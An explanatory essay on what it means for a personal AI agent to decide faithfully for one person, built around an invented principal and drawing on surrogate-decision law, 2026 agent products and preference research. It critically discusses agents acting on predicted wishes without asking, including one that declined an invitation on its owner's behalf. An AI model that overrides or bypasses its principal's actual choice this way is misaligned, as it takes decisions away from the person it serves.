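# What it means for a personal AI agent to be faithful to one person's values

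## What a personal proxy agent is and what it can be faithful to

A personal proxy agent is an AI system whose job is to decide, speak or act as one particular person would. That person is its principal. A principal may want the agent to answer a letter, turn down an invitation or sell some shares as she would have. Fidelity is how closely the agent matches what she would have done. Any claim of fidelity has to specify what the agent is faithful to, because an agent can be faithful to how she writes and badly wrong about what she wants.

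### Personal agents in public use

Several companies released agents of roughly this kind in the second half of 2026. Grok Bot appeared in beta on August 11. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) says the bots sign into the tools their owner already uses, learn how the owner likes things done, and come back only when something needs approval. Version 1.0 followed on November 2, and *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026; the company had changed its name) adds that the bots now offer to take on work nobody has assigned. Meta released Muse to adults in the United States on September 8. Muse can send email, book travel and negotiate for its user, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). A month earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written of an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".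 OpenAI released dots to paying ChatGPT subscribers on September 29. *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* (CBS News) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, compared using one to delegating work to a chief of staff.

These agents differ in how freely they can act. Muse plans a task itself but carries it out once the user has authorized it, and Schenck (2026), in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*, describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that watches for actions the user has not approved. While a dot is looking for useful work unprompted, it has read-only access to its owner's apps, so it cannot send or change anything, as Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*. A dot can still make decisions for its owner at other times. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarizes a trial by the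 journalist Casey Newton, whose dot declined a request to appear on a radio show because it clashed with his schedule. The decision was minor, but a calendar shows only that two engagements clash, not which one the owner would rather keep, and somebody keen on radio might have moved the other one.

### Ana, and three jobs for her agent

An invented principal will make the distinctions easier to follow. Ana is 58 and works for a town council. Her younger brother Marko cannot work, and she pays part of his rent. Her agent answers her mail and manages her savings, and she is wondering whether it should one day speak for her in hospital. Each job brings its own sort of decision:

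- A former colleague invites Ana to give a speech at a farewell dinner, on a Saturday when she normally visits Marko. The agent has to accept, decline or ask her.
- Share prices have fallen 15% in a month, and Ana's bank wants to know by Friday whether to sell her share fund.
- Ana has had a severe stroke and cannot communicate. A ventilator would probably keep her alive, with a poor chance that she will ever speak again, and the doctors ask whether she would want it.

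### Customizing, imitating and deciding

People use "personal AI" for systems that do quite different things for someone like Ana. A program that sorts her mail by her rules and drafts replies at the length she prefers is an assistant customized for her. If it writes to her sister and her sister can't tell whether Ana wrote the message, it is imitating Ana's voice. If it determines whether Ana will lend her sister money, it is deciding in Ana's place, whether or not the reply sounds like her.

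Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, draw part of this distinction: "personalized agents are tools customized for you; personal agents replicate you". By replication they mean matching a person's voice, reasoning and identity in conversation, and they test it by asking friends to pick out the real person in a chat. An agent that decides for Ana fits neither category well. It need not sound like her, so it could fail the chat test, but it must do more than a customized tool. In *Avatar Intelligence*, a position paper on long-running personal agents, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent must make decisions as its user would, not just answer in the user's preferred style. They consider Grok Bot, Muse and dots part of the way there, since users still set the goals and decide anything consequential.

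Much of the evidence on copying individuals comes from digital twins. Engineers had long used the term for models of physical products, but here it means a language model that is given data about a named individual and asked to answer as that individual. The data may be interview transcripts, published writing or survey answers; Wellyanto and colleagues mention twins based on a person's replies to 500 questions. Value cloning is narrower. It means building a model of one person's values from data about that person, for use in deciding on their behalf. A twin that fills in questionnaires as Ana would is a research instrument, and it starts to work as a proxy when somebody uses its answers to decide something.

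A proxy also doesn't have to be a whole copy. In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of personality, Brunet (2026) proposes the delegate, a partial clone with a limited task and a limited lifespan. Ana's agent is closer to that, since it can deal with the bank without knowing anything about her childhood. Brunet also separates fidelity to a target person from general human-likeness, because a chatbot can pass for human while resembling nobody in particular. He treats any degree of resemblance as a joint property of the system, the observer and the test. Ana's sister, who has known her for fifty years, and a bank clerk could disagree about whether the same letter sounds like Ana, and both could be right about what they were able to notice.

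### Four things an agent can be faithful to

The right answer to the bank's question depends on what the agent is meant to be faithful to. Suppose Ana has 110,000 euros on deposit and 70,000 in the share fund. In both earlier market falls, she sold all her shares within a week. She has told the agent that the savings must first cover Marko's rent, for which she wants 130,000 kept safe. The rest is for her own retirement, and she can wait out some bad years with that money. She will not draw on the fund for nine years, and a financial planner who considered only her retirement might well tell her to leave the fund alone.

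| Object of fidelity | The agent is faithful if | Its answer to the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | people who know Ana take its messages for hers | any answer, in two dry sentences signed "A." |
| Choices | it does what she would have done | sell all 70,000 |
| Values | it acts on what she cares about, with her own weighting | sell 20,000 to complete Marko's reserve, keep the rest |
| Interests | it does what is best for her | sell nothing |

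An agent that sold everything and sent a note in Ana's voice would be doing what she would probably do herself, and nobody at the bank would notice anything wrong. But it would go against the priorities she had spelled out and might leave her poorer at 70. The agent that sold 20,000 would follow her values, but it would fail a test that scored it against what she actually does in a falling market.

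The rows of the table can overlap. Marko's security is arguably among Ana's interests, since she would be miserable if he lost his flat, and that brings the last two rows closer together. But those rows remain distinct for the many people who care about things that do them no good. An agent that served only their welfare would ignore those things without telling them.

There is some evidence that matching a person's voice and matching their opinions are separate problems in practice as well as in principle. Wellyanto and colleagues describe another group's experiment, the Individual Turing Test, which used ten years of one volunteer's private messages and asked acquaintances to rank candidate replies by how plausibly each came from the volunteer. Fine-tuning, or training a model further on the messages, did better at everyday chat style. Methods that look up relevant old messages or stored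 memories when answering did better on personal opinions and preferences. With only one volunteer, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a builder who tunes an agent until it sounds like Ana may be working on a different problem from the one the bank has posed.

Choices and values are harder to pull apart, because choices can be observed and values mostly have to be inferred from them. The formal model that Wu and colleagues give makes the difficulty visible. They represent a user by a pair, (z, K), where z stands for stable traits such as values, decision style and attitude to risk, and K for the user's knowledge and experience. The agent follows a policy π that assigns probabilities to actions, given a context x and this representation. Learning then means choosing the policy and the representation so as to maximize the expected value of

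log π(o | x, z, K),

where o is what the user was observed to do in context x, while a measure of inconsistency across contexts stays below some limit ε. So the quantity the agent learns to match is behavior. Values enter only as a hidden cause of behavior, one that the system reconstructs backwards.

Different values can produce the same record. Ana sold in both earlier falls, perhaps because she was afraid for Marko's rent, or perhaps because she cannot bear to watch a number go down. Both explanations fit the two sales. They predict different choices only once Marko's reserve is full, when she would hold if her fear was for his rent and sell if she cannot bear the falling number. The limit on inconsistency helps a little by favoring an explanation that also makes sense of her mail and travel bookings, but it cannot choose between two explanations that are each consistent. More records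 of the same kind would fit both, so one would have to ask her or wait for a case where the predictions differ.

Which kinds of faithfulness matter most depends on the task. When the agent declines the farewell dinner, sounding like Ana matters somewhat, because a stiff refusal could hurt an old colleague. In the hospital, it hardly matters and could do harm, because her family may find it harder to doubt a wrong answer that sounds like her.

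### Predicting a choice and having permission to make it

Even if the agent predicts Ana's decisions correctly 95 times in 100, that accuracy does not give it permission to make them. Evidence can support a prediction about Ana, but only Ana can give permission. Her sister could probably guess that Ana would sell the fund, but the bank would rightly ignore a sale order from her sister. Ana can also authorize a broker who has no idea what she would choose and uses professional judgment instead.

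Current products already respect the difference in some cases. Riley describes an early tester of dots who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed and prepared the invoice, but waited for his approval before sending it, even though he almost certainly wanted to be paid. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry out digital work, builds the separation into its definitions. It treats permissions as part of the task, along with the goal and constraints, and leaves the model to interpret the situation and weigh options, so improving the model doesn't change the permissions.

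Other people's authority also limits what an agent may do for its principal. Wu and colleagues imagine an agent that acts for a project manager when engineers find a serious defect on the day of a product launch. The agent may postpone the internal launch and tell the affected teams. It may not waive the engineers' objection or change what the sales team has promised a customer, because those decisions belong to other people. Even a perfect copy of the manager would face the same limits, since the manager lacks the authority to make those decisions.

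Near certainty that Ana would say yes is a weaker reason for an agent to act without asking than it looks, although friends borrow each other's things on that basis. The agent's guesses about what Ana wants and whether she would mind come from the same model of her, so an error in one is likely to turn up in the other. For example, an agent that wrongly takes her for a panicky seller will also expect her to be grateful for a quick sale. Asking her brings in information from outside the model.

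But asking takes effort from Ana. If 200 messages a month need a reply and the agent asks about each of them, she gains very little. If it never asks and is right 95% of the time, ten people a month get an answer she would not have given. Wu and colleagues try to put this trade-off into a single score, U − λP. U is the net value of the agent's work, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. P is the human effort of supervising it, where 1 means as much effort as doing the job without the agent, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. For a given U, every extra question lowers the score. That seems right for a routine message about a parking permit, but less obviously right for the ventilator or the share fund, where Ana may want to make the decision herself even if the agent would have made the same one. A builder who uses the score has to count that wish as part of U, or an agent could score higher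 by taking the decision away from her.

Their paper also defines four levels of authority, from L0, where the user is involved in every step and decision, to L3, where the agent runs a delegated domain alone and the user audits afterwards. One agent can hold different levels in different domains, and the user can revoke any of them. Ana might allow L3 for parking permits, but for her savings something like L1, where she still makes the key decisions.

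### When the principal can still be asked

Once Ana is unconscious, she can no longer correct the agent. While she is well, its predictions mainly save her from answering questions. She can overrule a prediction beforehand or complain afterwards, and her complaints are the best data the agent will get about where its model of her is wrong. She can also stop it from managing her savings at any time.

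After the stroke, nobody can compare the agent's guess with Ana's answer, and she cannot withdraw her trust. Any authority the agent has must come from something she arranged earlier or from other people. Medicine has long used surrogates, people who decide for a patient who cannot, under standards such as substituted judgment (decide as the patient would have) and best interests (choose what is best for the patient). The agent's record is also a poor guide, because it may contain thousands of Ana's replies and corrections but no decision about a ventilator.

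Cases where Ana is merely out of reach fall between these two. If the bank's deadline passes while she is on a long flight, she will later read what happened and have a view on it, so the agent has good reason to prefer whatever she could most easily undo. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, where a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. Their agent first looks for a later departure, and brings the clash back to the user if neither engagement can move.

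The case is harder if Ana has a high fever. She can answer the agent's questions, but she says something she would not have said last week, so the agent's model of her conflicts with her own words. The model may sometimes be the better guide to what she wants. But few people would knowingly let an agent overrule them whenever they seem unlike themselves, and Ana would need to be able to correct the model the agent would be relying on.

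## Deciding as the person would or for the person's good

Someone who has to decide for Ana after her stroke can follow substituted judgment, which means choosing what she would have chosen, or best interests, which means choosing what is best for her. Courts and ethicists developed these standards for human surrogates and still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. An agent needs to follow one of them, or a stated mixture, before anyone can judge whether it decided well.

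*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A surrogate using substituted judgment makes the decision the patient would make in the present circumstances if she were competent. A surrogate using best interests chooses what would benefit her most, judged by what a reasonable person would prefer in those circumstances.

Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate two parts of substituted judgment. The first is the counterfactual question of what the patient would decide in her present situation if she had capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision. The second is the normative claim that the right decision is the one she would make. Accuracy tests are relevant only to the first. Even if an agent could predict Ana's choices perfectly, someone who cared mainly about her welfare could accept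 every prediction and still object to acting on it.

### Marko's rent after the stroke

Suppose Ana survives but can no longer make decisions or communicate. Her pension covers a place in a public care home. A private home, where she would have her own room and daily physiotherapy, costs 1,500 euros a month more. She still has 180,000 euros in savings. She had set aside 130,000 of that for Marko's rent, and was paying 600 a month toward the rent.

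If the only aim is Ana's own health and comfort, the rent payments should stop, and her savings will buy ten years in the private home. If her stated priorities govern, Marko's 130,000 stays where it is and covers his rent for 18 years, while the other 50,000 keeps Ana in the private home for 33 months. Paying both bills out of the whole sum would work for about seven years. (These figures ignore interest and rising prices.)

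Substituted judgment doesn't automatically mean keeping the 130,000 intact, though. Ana chose that figure when she expected a healthy retirement, and substituted judgment depends on what she would choose knowing how she lives now. She might think that Marko could manage with a smaller reserve, or that a nicer room would be wasted on her.

Judges first used substituted judgment in 1816, according to the history in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* (1977), when an English court approved a gift from an incompetent person's estate to someone whom that person had no duty to support. The court tried to act on the motives the person would have had. The gift would have been hard to justify on a narrow view of the person's interests, since giving money away seldom makes the giver better off.

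### From Quinlan to Cruzan

American courts later applied the standard to life-sustaining treatment. Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a vegetative state, and her father wanted authority to have her respirator turned off. In *In re Quinlan* (1976), the New Jersey Supreme Court imagined her "miraculously lucid for an interval", with the same prognosis, and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the respirator. But the judges thought the remarks her friends remembered were too weak as evidence to show whether she would. They let her guardian and family judge whether she would refuse the treatment, and were willing to accept a refusal partly because they believed the overwhelming majority of people would refuse in her place. The court therefore relied on her family's judgment and an assumption about people in general, without establishing what Karen herself would have chosen.

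In *Saikewicz*, the Massachusetts court approved withholding chemotherapy from Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukemia. He had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to make a decision of this kind. Most people with his illness chose chemotherapy, but the court held that the main test was "subjective in nature". It had to find what this man would want, which might differ from what most people think wise. That meant the decision he would make if he were competent, "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". Unlike people who accept chemotherapy, Saikewicz would have felt the pain, and perhaps the restraints, without knowing the reason for them.

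Applying that formula means imagining an odd sort of person, who can weigh the options but also considers what it will be like to undergo them without understanding what is happening. In 1981, New York's highest court considered a similar patient and called it "unrealistic" to ask what he would want if he were competent. The formula makes more sense for Ana, because she had 58 years to form views. The clause about incompetency also matters for her, because a private room is worth less to her if she won't notice it, and a home with the same staff every day may be worth more if strangers will frighten her.

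Nancy Cruzan lost consciousness in a car crash in 1983 and never regained it. Her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her by tube. At 25, she had told a housemate that if she were sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live "at least halfway normally". The trial court found this sufficient, but Missouri's supreme court did not. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may demand clear and convincing evidence of the patient's own wishes, and need not accept what close relatives believe the patient would want. The majority reasoned that somebody may still correct a mistaken decision to continue treatment, but nobody can correct a wrongful withdrawal.

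*Cruzan* did not oblige other states to be as strict as Missouri, but it does separate the standard for a decision from the amount of proof required. Say Ana once told her sister, after visiting a friend in hospital, that she would hate to end up on machines. In New Jersey in 1976, her family could have given that remark some weight along with everything else they knew about her. In Missouri, the remark would probably not have been enough. Cruzan's own remarks were not, partly because they did not mention withdrawing treatment or feeding. Someone building an agent also has to choose both a standard and how much proof to require. The agent could use substituted judgment for every decision, but act on thin evidence when it pays Marko's next month of rent and only on a clear statement when the decision is about the ventilator.

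In the 1985 *Conroy* case, as the U.S. Supreme Court summarizes it, a New Jersey court tried to match the standard for refusing treatment to the evidence of the patient's wishes. If the evidence was clear, a surrogate could refuse treatment on her behalf. If there was only some trustworthy evidence, the surrogate could refuse if the burdens of her life markedly outweighed its satisfactions. If there was no evidence, the surrogate could refuse only if her suffering was bad enough to make treatment inhumane. In all other cases the court preferred to preserve life. Under this scheme, welfare counts for more when less is known about the person.

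Courts have also raised much the same objection to both standards. New York's highest court rejected substituted judgment, reasoning that no person or court should decide what quality of life is acceptable for somebody else. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected best interests for almost the same reason and adopted substituted judgment.

### Which comes first

Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority in medical ethics for a surrogate deciding on a patient's behalf. The surrogate follows the patient's expressed wishes if there are any, ideally in an advance directive, a document in which she states while competent what care she wants later. If there are none, he works out what she would probably have chosen from her values, earlier decisions and remarks. He goes by her best interests only if she was never competent or nobody knows enough about her to work out her choice.

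Explicit instructions come first partly because they are better evidence than guesses. Funer and Hempeler take another reason from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". By signing one, Ana would make a decision, much as she does when she signs a will, whereas even a confident prediction that she would refuse a ventilator is only evidence of what she would decide.

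Instructions can go out of date. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matter of Guardianship of Roe* (1981), a judge gives great weight to a preference that someone expressed while presumed competent, unless she lacked capacity at the time or would, on reflection, decide differently in her changed circumstances. The exception for changed circumstances is sensible, but anyone who dislikes what a person said can claim that she would now decide differently. Courts sometimes depart far from a person's stated beliefs. WBUR's *Making Medical Decisions For Mentally Incompetent A Difficult Task* (2012) discusses a case from that year in which a Massachusetts judge ordered an abortion for a mentally ill woman who described herself as "very Catholic" and opposed to abortion. An appeal court quickly overturned the order.

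### Three legal formulas

English law does not use this order. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, anyone who decides for a person without capacity must do so in that person's best interests. Section 4 lists what the decision-maker has to consider:

- whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when;
- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity;
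- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision;
- any other factors she would be likely to consider.

He must also help her take part in the decision as far as practicable. Where practicable and appropriate, he must consult her carers, anyone she named as someone to consult, and anyone to whom she gave a lasting power of attorney, which is authority to decide for her that continues if she loses capacity.

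Most of that list would work equally well for substituted judgment. But the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* state that best interests is an objective test, not a test of what the person would have wanted, and that no factor has priority over another. So a decision-maker could find that Ana would have put Marko first and still spend the money on her care. Or he could put Marko first, since the notes mention that people often consider family obligations when deciding how to spend their money.

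Advance refusals of treatment are an exception, because an attorney cannot override a valid one. Section 12 of the Act also limits an attorney to making reasonable gifts on customary occasions, such as birthdays and weddings, or to charities the person might have supported. Monthly rent for a brother fits neither description, so Ana would do well to settle the matter while she can. Her agent could not be the attorney, because the Act requires an adult human being for welfare decisions and either an adult or a trust corporation for property. Software could only advise whoever held the power.

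The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has led to a rule that gives welfare much less weight. In General Comment 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention says that when nobody can determine an adult's will and preferences even after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" should replace best interests. The comment is the committee's reading of the treaty and does not bind national courts as a statute would.

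The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many US states have adopted, combines both standards. Under section 114, the person who holds the power must act in line with the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise in her best interest. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave him.

| Formula | What governs the decision | Role of a predicted preference |
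|---|---|---|
| *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, section 4 | the person's best interests, judged objectively | one consideration among several |
| General Comment 1 | the best interpretation of her will and preferences | may settle the matter when her will is unknown |
| Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 114 | her reasonable expectations if actually known, otherwise her best interest | doubtful, since an inference may not count as knowledge |

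The words "actually known" could matter a great deal for value cloning. Ana told her agent about the 130,000, so anyone who reads that message knows what she expected, but she never mentioned care homes. If a model of her values predicts that she would cut Marko's reserve to 90,000 to pay for one, the prediction is an inference, and on a strict reading of section 114 her attorney should set it aside and do what is best for her. Under General Comment 1, the same inference might be the best interpretation available.

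### Whether matching a choice respects autonomy

The court in *Saikewicz* recommended substituted judgment for its "straightforward respect for the integrity and autonomy of the individual". Ana, for example, has arranged her money around her brother for years. If her surrogate keeps paying his rent, her priorities continue to shape her life. Spending everything on her room would replace them with the surrogate's own idea of a good life.

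But a surrogate could arrive at the option Ana would have picked by tossing a coin, which would show her no respect. Wilkinson and colleagues report that some critics think a surrogate should decide for the reasons the patient herself would have relied on. They also doubt that substituted judgment respects anyone's autonomy if surrogates often get the answer wrong, as they seem to in a third or more of end-of-life cases.

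The ethicist Marco Annoni has made a more basic objection to the personalized patient preference predictor, a proposed AI model that would learn from a patient's own writings and records to predict which treatment she would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues set out his reasoning in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), a reply defending their proposal. Annoni holds that a person exercises autonomy by actually consenting, explicitly and to something specific, which an unconscious patient cannot do. He argues that if acting on her presumed values were a weaker way of respecting her autonomy, it should also count as respect when she is awake. A doctor could then give her a placebo without telling her, on a reasonable guess that she would prefer it, and claim to have respected her autonomy. Annoni finds that unacceptable.

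Earp and colleagues reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and takes different forms in different circumstances. When a patient can choose, her choice comes first, and deceiving her undermines it. When she cannot, the surrogate should look first to her advance directive and then to her broader values, which respects her more than relying on other people's views of her good. This seems a good answer to the placebo case, because the doctor there could have asked the patient and was wrong not to.

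Their examples are less convincing. Ethicists accept advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, repeat prescriptions and the emergency treatment of unconscious patients, they argue, even though all of these fall short of Annoni's demand. In most of these cases, the patient signed a form or agreed to the first prescription. Emergency treatment needs no such act, but doctors can justify it by urgent need, without appealing to autonomy. So the examples show that one act of consent can cover many later details. It doesn't follow that a prediction can stand in for consent when the patient never consented to anything.

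The dispute may change little in practice for an unconscious patient. Annoni himself thinks the predictor could help surrogates honor the patient's identity, and Earp and colleagues welcome that as another reason to use it. Both sides also agree that a prediction cannot replace a conscious patient's choice. Most personal agents work for people who are awake and well, so an agent that quietly does what Ana would probably want, when it could have asked her, is acting uncomfortably like the doctor who gives the placebo.

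### When the question has no single answer

Substituted judgment also assumes that there is something Ana would choose. If she spends her lucid hour picturing herself in the public home, half aware of a stranger in the next bed, she might choose the private home. If the doctors tell her that she will notice very little, and Marko is sitting beside her, she might choose the larger reserve. Both are fair ways to imagine that hour, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing about predictions for children, accept that the best answer may sometimes be "it depends". They also distinguish what a person would choose from what she would later endorse, which can differ because living through a treatment can change what someone cares about.

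A predicted probability can hide this problem. Suppose an agent reports a 60% chance that Ana would choose the private home. This could mean that there is a definite fact about her choice but the agent has too little data to find it, or that she would choose the home in about 60% of the fair versions and the reserve in the rest. More of her old messages would help only in the first case. While Ana is well, the agent could check by describing the choice to her in several ways, some weeks apart, and seeing whether her answer changes. After the stroke nobody can run that check, and if the model's prediction changes with the wording, the cause may be a flaw in the model rather than anything about Ana.

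Substituted judgment can still give some guidance despite this. Ana would probably not put Marko out of his flat for a nicer room, however the situation was described to her, which rules out spending everything on the private home. But her likely wishes don't settle whether to guard the full reserve or pay both bills from the whole sum, so the surrogate needs another basis for that choice, such as Ana's welfare.

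### Authenticity

The philosopher Daniel Brudney argues that authenticity matters more than autonomy when someone decides for a patient who cannot. On this view, what the patient would have chosen matters because it shows which decision fits the person she was, and the surrogate does not have to pretend that the patient is choosing.

This account avoids Annoni's objection because it does not include the claim that an unconscious patient exercises autonomy. It also handles indeterminate cases better, because several decisions can fit one person. For example, guarding Marko's reserve and splitting the money would both be in character for Ana, but stopping his rent would not.

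But people are entitled to act out of character. If Ana were well and wanted to spend Marko's reserve on a boat, nobody could stop her just because it was unlike her. So authenticity can take priority over autonomy only when there is no actual choice to respect. Someone also has to decide which of Ana's habits reflect who she really is. Her sister might attribute the two share sales to a caution that is central to Ana's character, while Ana might call them a weakness she wants to overcome.

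### Predictions as evidence of what is good for someone

A predicted preference can be useful even if it does not decide the matter. Wilkinson and colleagues give some reasons why the views of a child's later self could bear on the child's best interests, and these reasons apply fairly well to Ana. People usually know their own circumstances, and how they respond to hardship, better than others do. What they value also affects how good or bad an outcome is for them. And a prediction that a patient will fight a treatment counts against the treatment, because forcing it on her would harm her.

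In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose best-interests decisions as a relatively uncontroversial use for AI preference predictors. They argue that predictors could make these decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster, and that the decisions are common enough in intensive care for this to matter. Their argument is meant to hold even if we fully accept the objection that predictors rely on impersonal information. That seems plausible, since a surrogate who asks what a reasonable person would prefer is already using information about people in general.

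Accuracy is harder to define here. While Ana is well, one can compare a predicted choice with her actual choice, but nobody can look up what was best for her. Wilkinson and colleagues find it difficult to say whether predicting a young person's future wishes with 80% accuracy would be better than having parents or professionals assess her best interests. Treating Ana's predicted wish to protect Marko as one consideration among several also has a drawback for her, because the decision-maker may decide that the others outweigh it.

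### What surrogates themselves want to do

Human surrogates do not always follow the standard that ethicists assign them. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed 26 Americans who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. They asked each surrogate about a hypothetical algorithm that would predict a patient's choice from the preferences of similar patients. Twenty-one supported using the algorithm if it made surrogates more accurate.

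The other five did not. The paper's abstract attributes all five refusals to a reliance on best interests, but in the detailed results only two of the five give that reason. One of the others worried that the algorithm might be biased against underrepresented groups, and another doubted that it would have good information about a patient who had nobody close. The tally of themes also lists six participants who said they didn't need the tool because they used best interests, so at least one of its supporters must have said this too. The researchers used a small convenience sample, so the proportion means little. Still, a predictor of Ana's choices would be of limited use to a surrogate who is not trying to follow them.

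There was more agreement about authority, with 24 of the 26 saying that the surrogate should decide whether to use the prediction. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their families stress. They suggest that patients and surrogates discuss how decisions will be made as well as which treatments the patient wants, and that a patient who cannot reach agreement with the surrogate should consider appointing someone else. Ana could have that conversation with her sister now. Before she chooses her attorney, she needs to know whether her sister would put Ana's comfort before Marko's rent whatever the agent predicted.

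### The two standards as instructions

Ana also has to tell the agent which standard to use. In either case, if she has left a valid instruction that covers the decision, the agent should follow it. Otherwise, an instruction for substituted judgment might read:

> Work out what Ana would choose if she were able to decide for an hour and knew the facts of her present condition, including how she will experience each option. Start with what she has said about this kind of decision, then use her stated priorities, then what she did in similar cases. Do not change the answer because it seems unwise. If the evidence supports more than one answer, give her attorney each one and explain what the difference depends on.

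For best interests, in roughly the English form, it might read:

> Recommend what is best for Ana overall. Wait if the decision can be delayed and she may recover the ability to make it. Consider her health, her comfort, her money, her past and present wishes, and the people she cares about, and do not base the recommendation on any one of these alone. Consult her attorney and her carers. If you recommend something she would not have chosen, say so and explain why.

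In deciding how to use the savings, an agent following the substituted-judgment instruction would start from the 130,000 and reduce it only on evidence that Ana would have done so. An agent following the best-interests instruction might recommend the private home and suggest paying both bills for a year, then reviewing how much the physiotherapy was helping. Either agent could make a reasonable case to her attorney.

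The line about unwise choices will cause trouble well before any stroke. If the agent followed it when answering the bank's question about the share fund, it would probably do what Ana did in her two earlier panics, and she may not want an agent that copies her frightened decisions.

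## Which of a person's preferences the agent should copy

"Do what Ana prefers" is an incomplete instruction because Ana's preferences conflict. When share prices fall, she wants to sell. On a calm day, she says that any money not needed for Marko's reserve should stay invested. She might want something else if she knew more about past market falls, and she may also wish she were less easily frightened. The agent has to answer the bank by Friday, so its builder must specify which of these preferences it follows. Otherwise, the choice of language model may accidentally determine which one it follows.

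### What Ana says and what she does

Stated preferences are the ones Ana puts into words, in her instructions and her answers to questions. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built on language models, calls them explicit preferences and notes that an agent can use them without further inference. An agent that relies on them can make mistakes when she leaves something out. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveler who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveler never thought to rule out.

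Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from Ana's choices, assuming that she chooses what she prefers. The agent needs a record of both what she chose and what she turned down, and a bank statement shows only what she chose. The inference goes wrong when something other than preference caused the choice. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction among the things that revealed preferences mix up with values. For example, Ana puts 20 euros into every office collection because her colleagues can see the envelope go round. An agent that learned from this might send 20 euros to everyone who emails her about a collection.

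Ellis and Huang compared past choices with written instructions in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. An agent that saw only the 13 choices matched 74% of the person's later choices. An agent that saw only the instructions matched 71%, and one that knew nothing about the person matched 65%. Two past choices worked as well as the instructions, provided they came from pairs where the choice was less obvious. The instructions did worse largely because people wrote them badly. When the researchers had a language model describe each person's 13 choices in words, an agent using that description matched 73%.

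Choices did better than written instructions on average, but only by three points, and the instructions worked better for 28% of people. Leaving out ties, 56% of people picked the agent that was better for them, which is not significantly better than chance. A builder should therefore test both sources with Ana rather than ask her which one to use.

The experiment can't show which source is closer to what people value, because it scored both against people's later choices. If someone chose badly both times, the agent got credit for matching the mistake. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and actions differ, for example because she is impatient or wants to look good.

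They also gave agents both sources and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the builder of Ana's agent has not specified which source takes priority, switching to another company's model could change what the agent does with her shares.

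### What she would want if she knew more

In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton describes a way to correct a person's preferences for ignorance. Suppose the person is Ana, and Ana-Plus is an imagined version of her with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. Ana's corrected preferences are those Ana-Plus would want Ana to have if Ana-Plus were to find herself in Ana's actual position. These can differ from what Ana-Plus wants for herself. For instance, Ana-Plus has no use for more information because she already has it all.

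Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the version of him who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, such as water. Railton offers this as an account of what is good for a person, so an agent that used it would lean toward serving the person's best interests. But the account starts from the person's own desires, and Lonnie would probably agree afterwards that he had really wanted water.

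Nobody can consult Ana-Plus, so the agent would have to infer her views from Ana's circumstances and from how Ana's wishes have changed when she learned new things. Railton admits that giving a person all this information may disturb the desires one is trying to measure.

Connie Rosati raises two deeper objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. The first is that Ana may not care what Ana-Plus wants for her. Suppose Ana is blunt with her friends. Ana-Plus needs empathy to understand fully how that feels to them, but if Ana has none, she may not care about the wishes of her empathetic double. The second objection is that no single person could appreciate all the lives Ana might lead. Fully appreciating a life of close attention to others takes a different sort of character from fully appreciating a life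 of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could do both would have no stable personality from which to prefer either.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also argues that the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, the blogger gwern's outline of his argument, distinguishes two ways an adviser might learn what different lives are like. She could live them one after another and remember them all, but someone who remembers forty years as a concert pianist cannot find out how Ana's job at the council feels to a person who has never done anything else. She could instead forget each life before starting the next, but then each verdict comes from inside one life, the verdicts may conflict, and it is unclear how anyone should weigh them.

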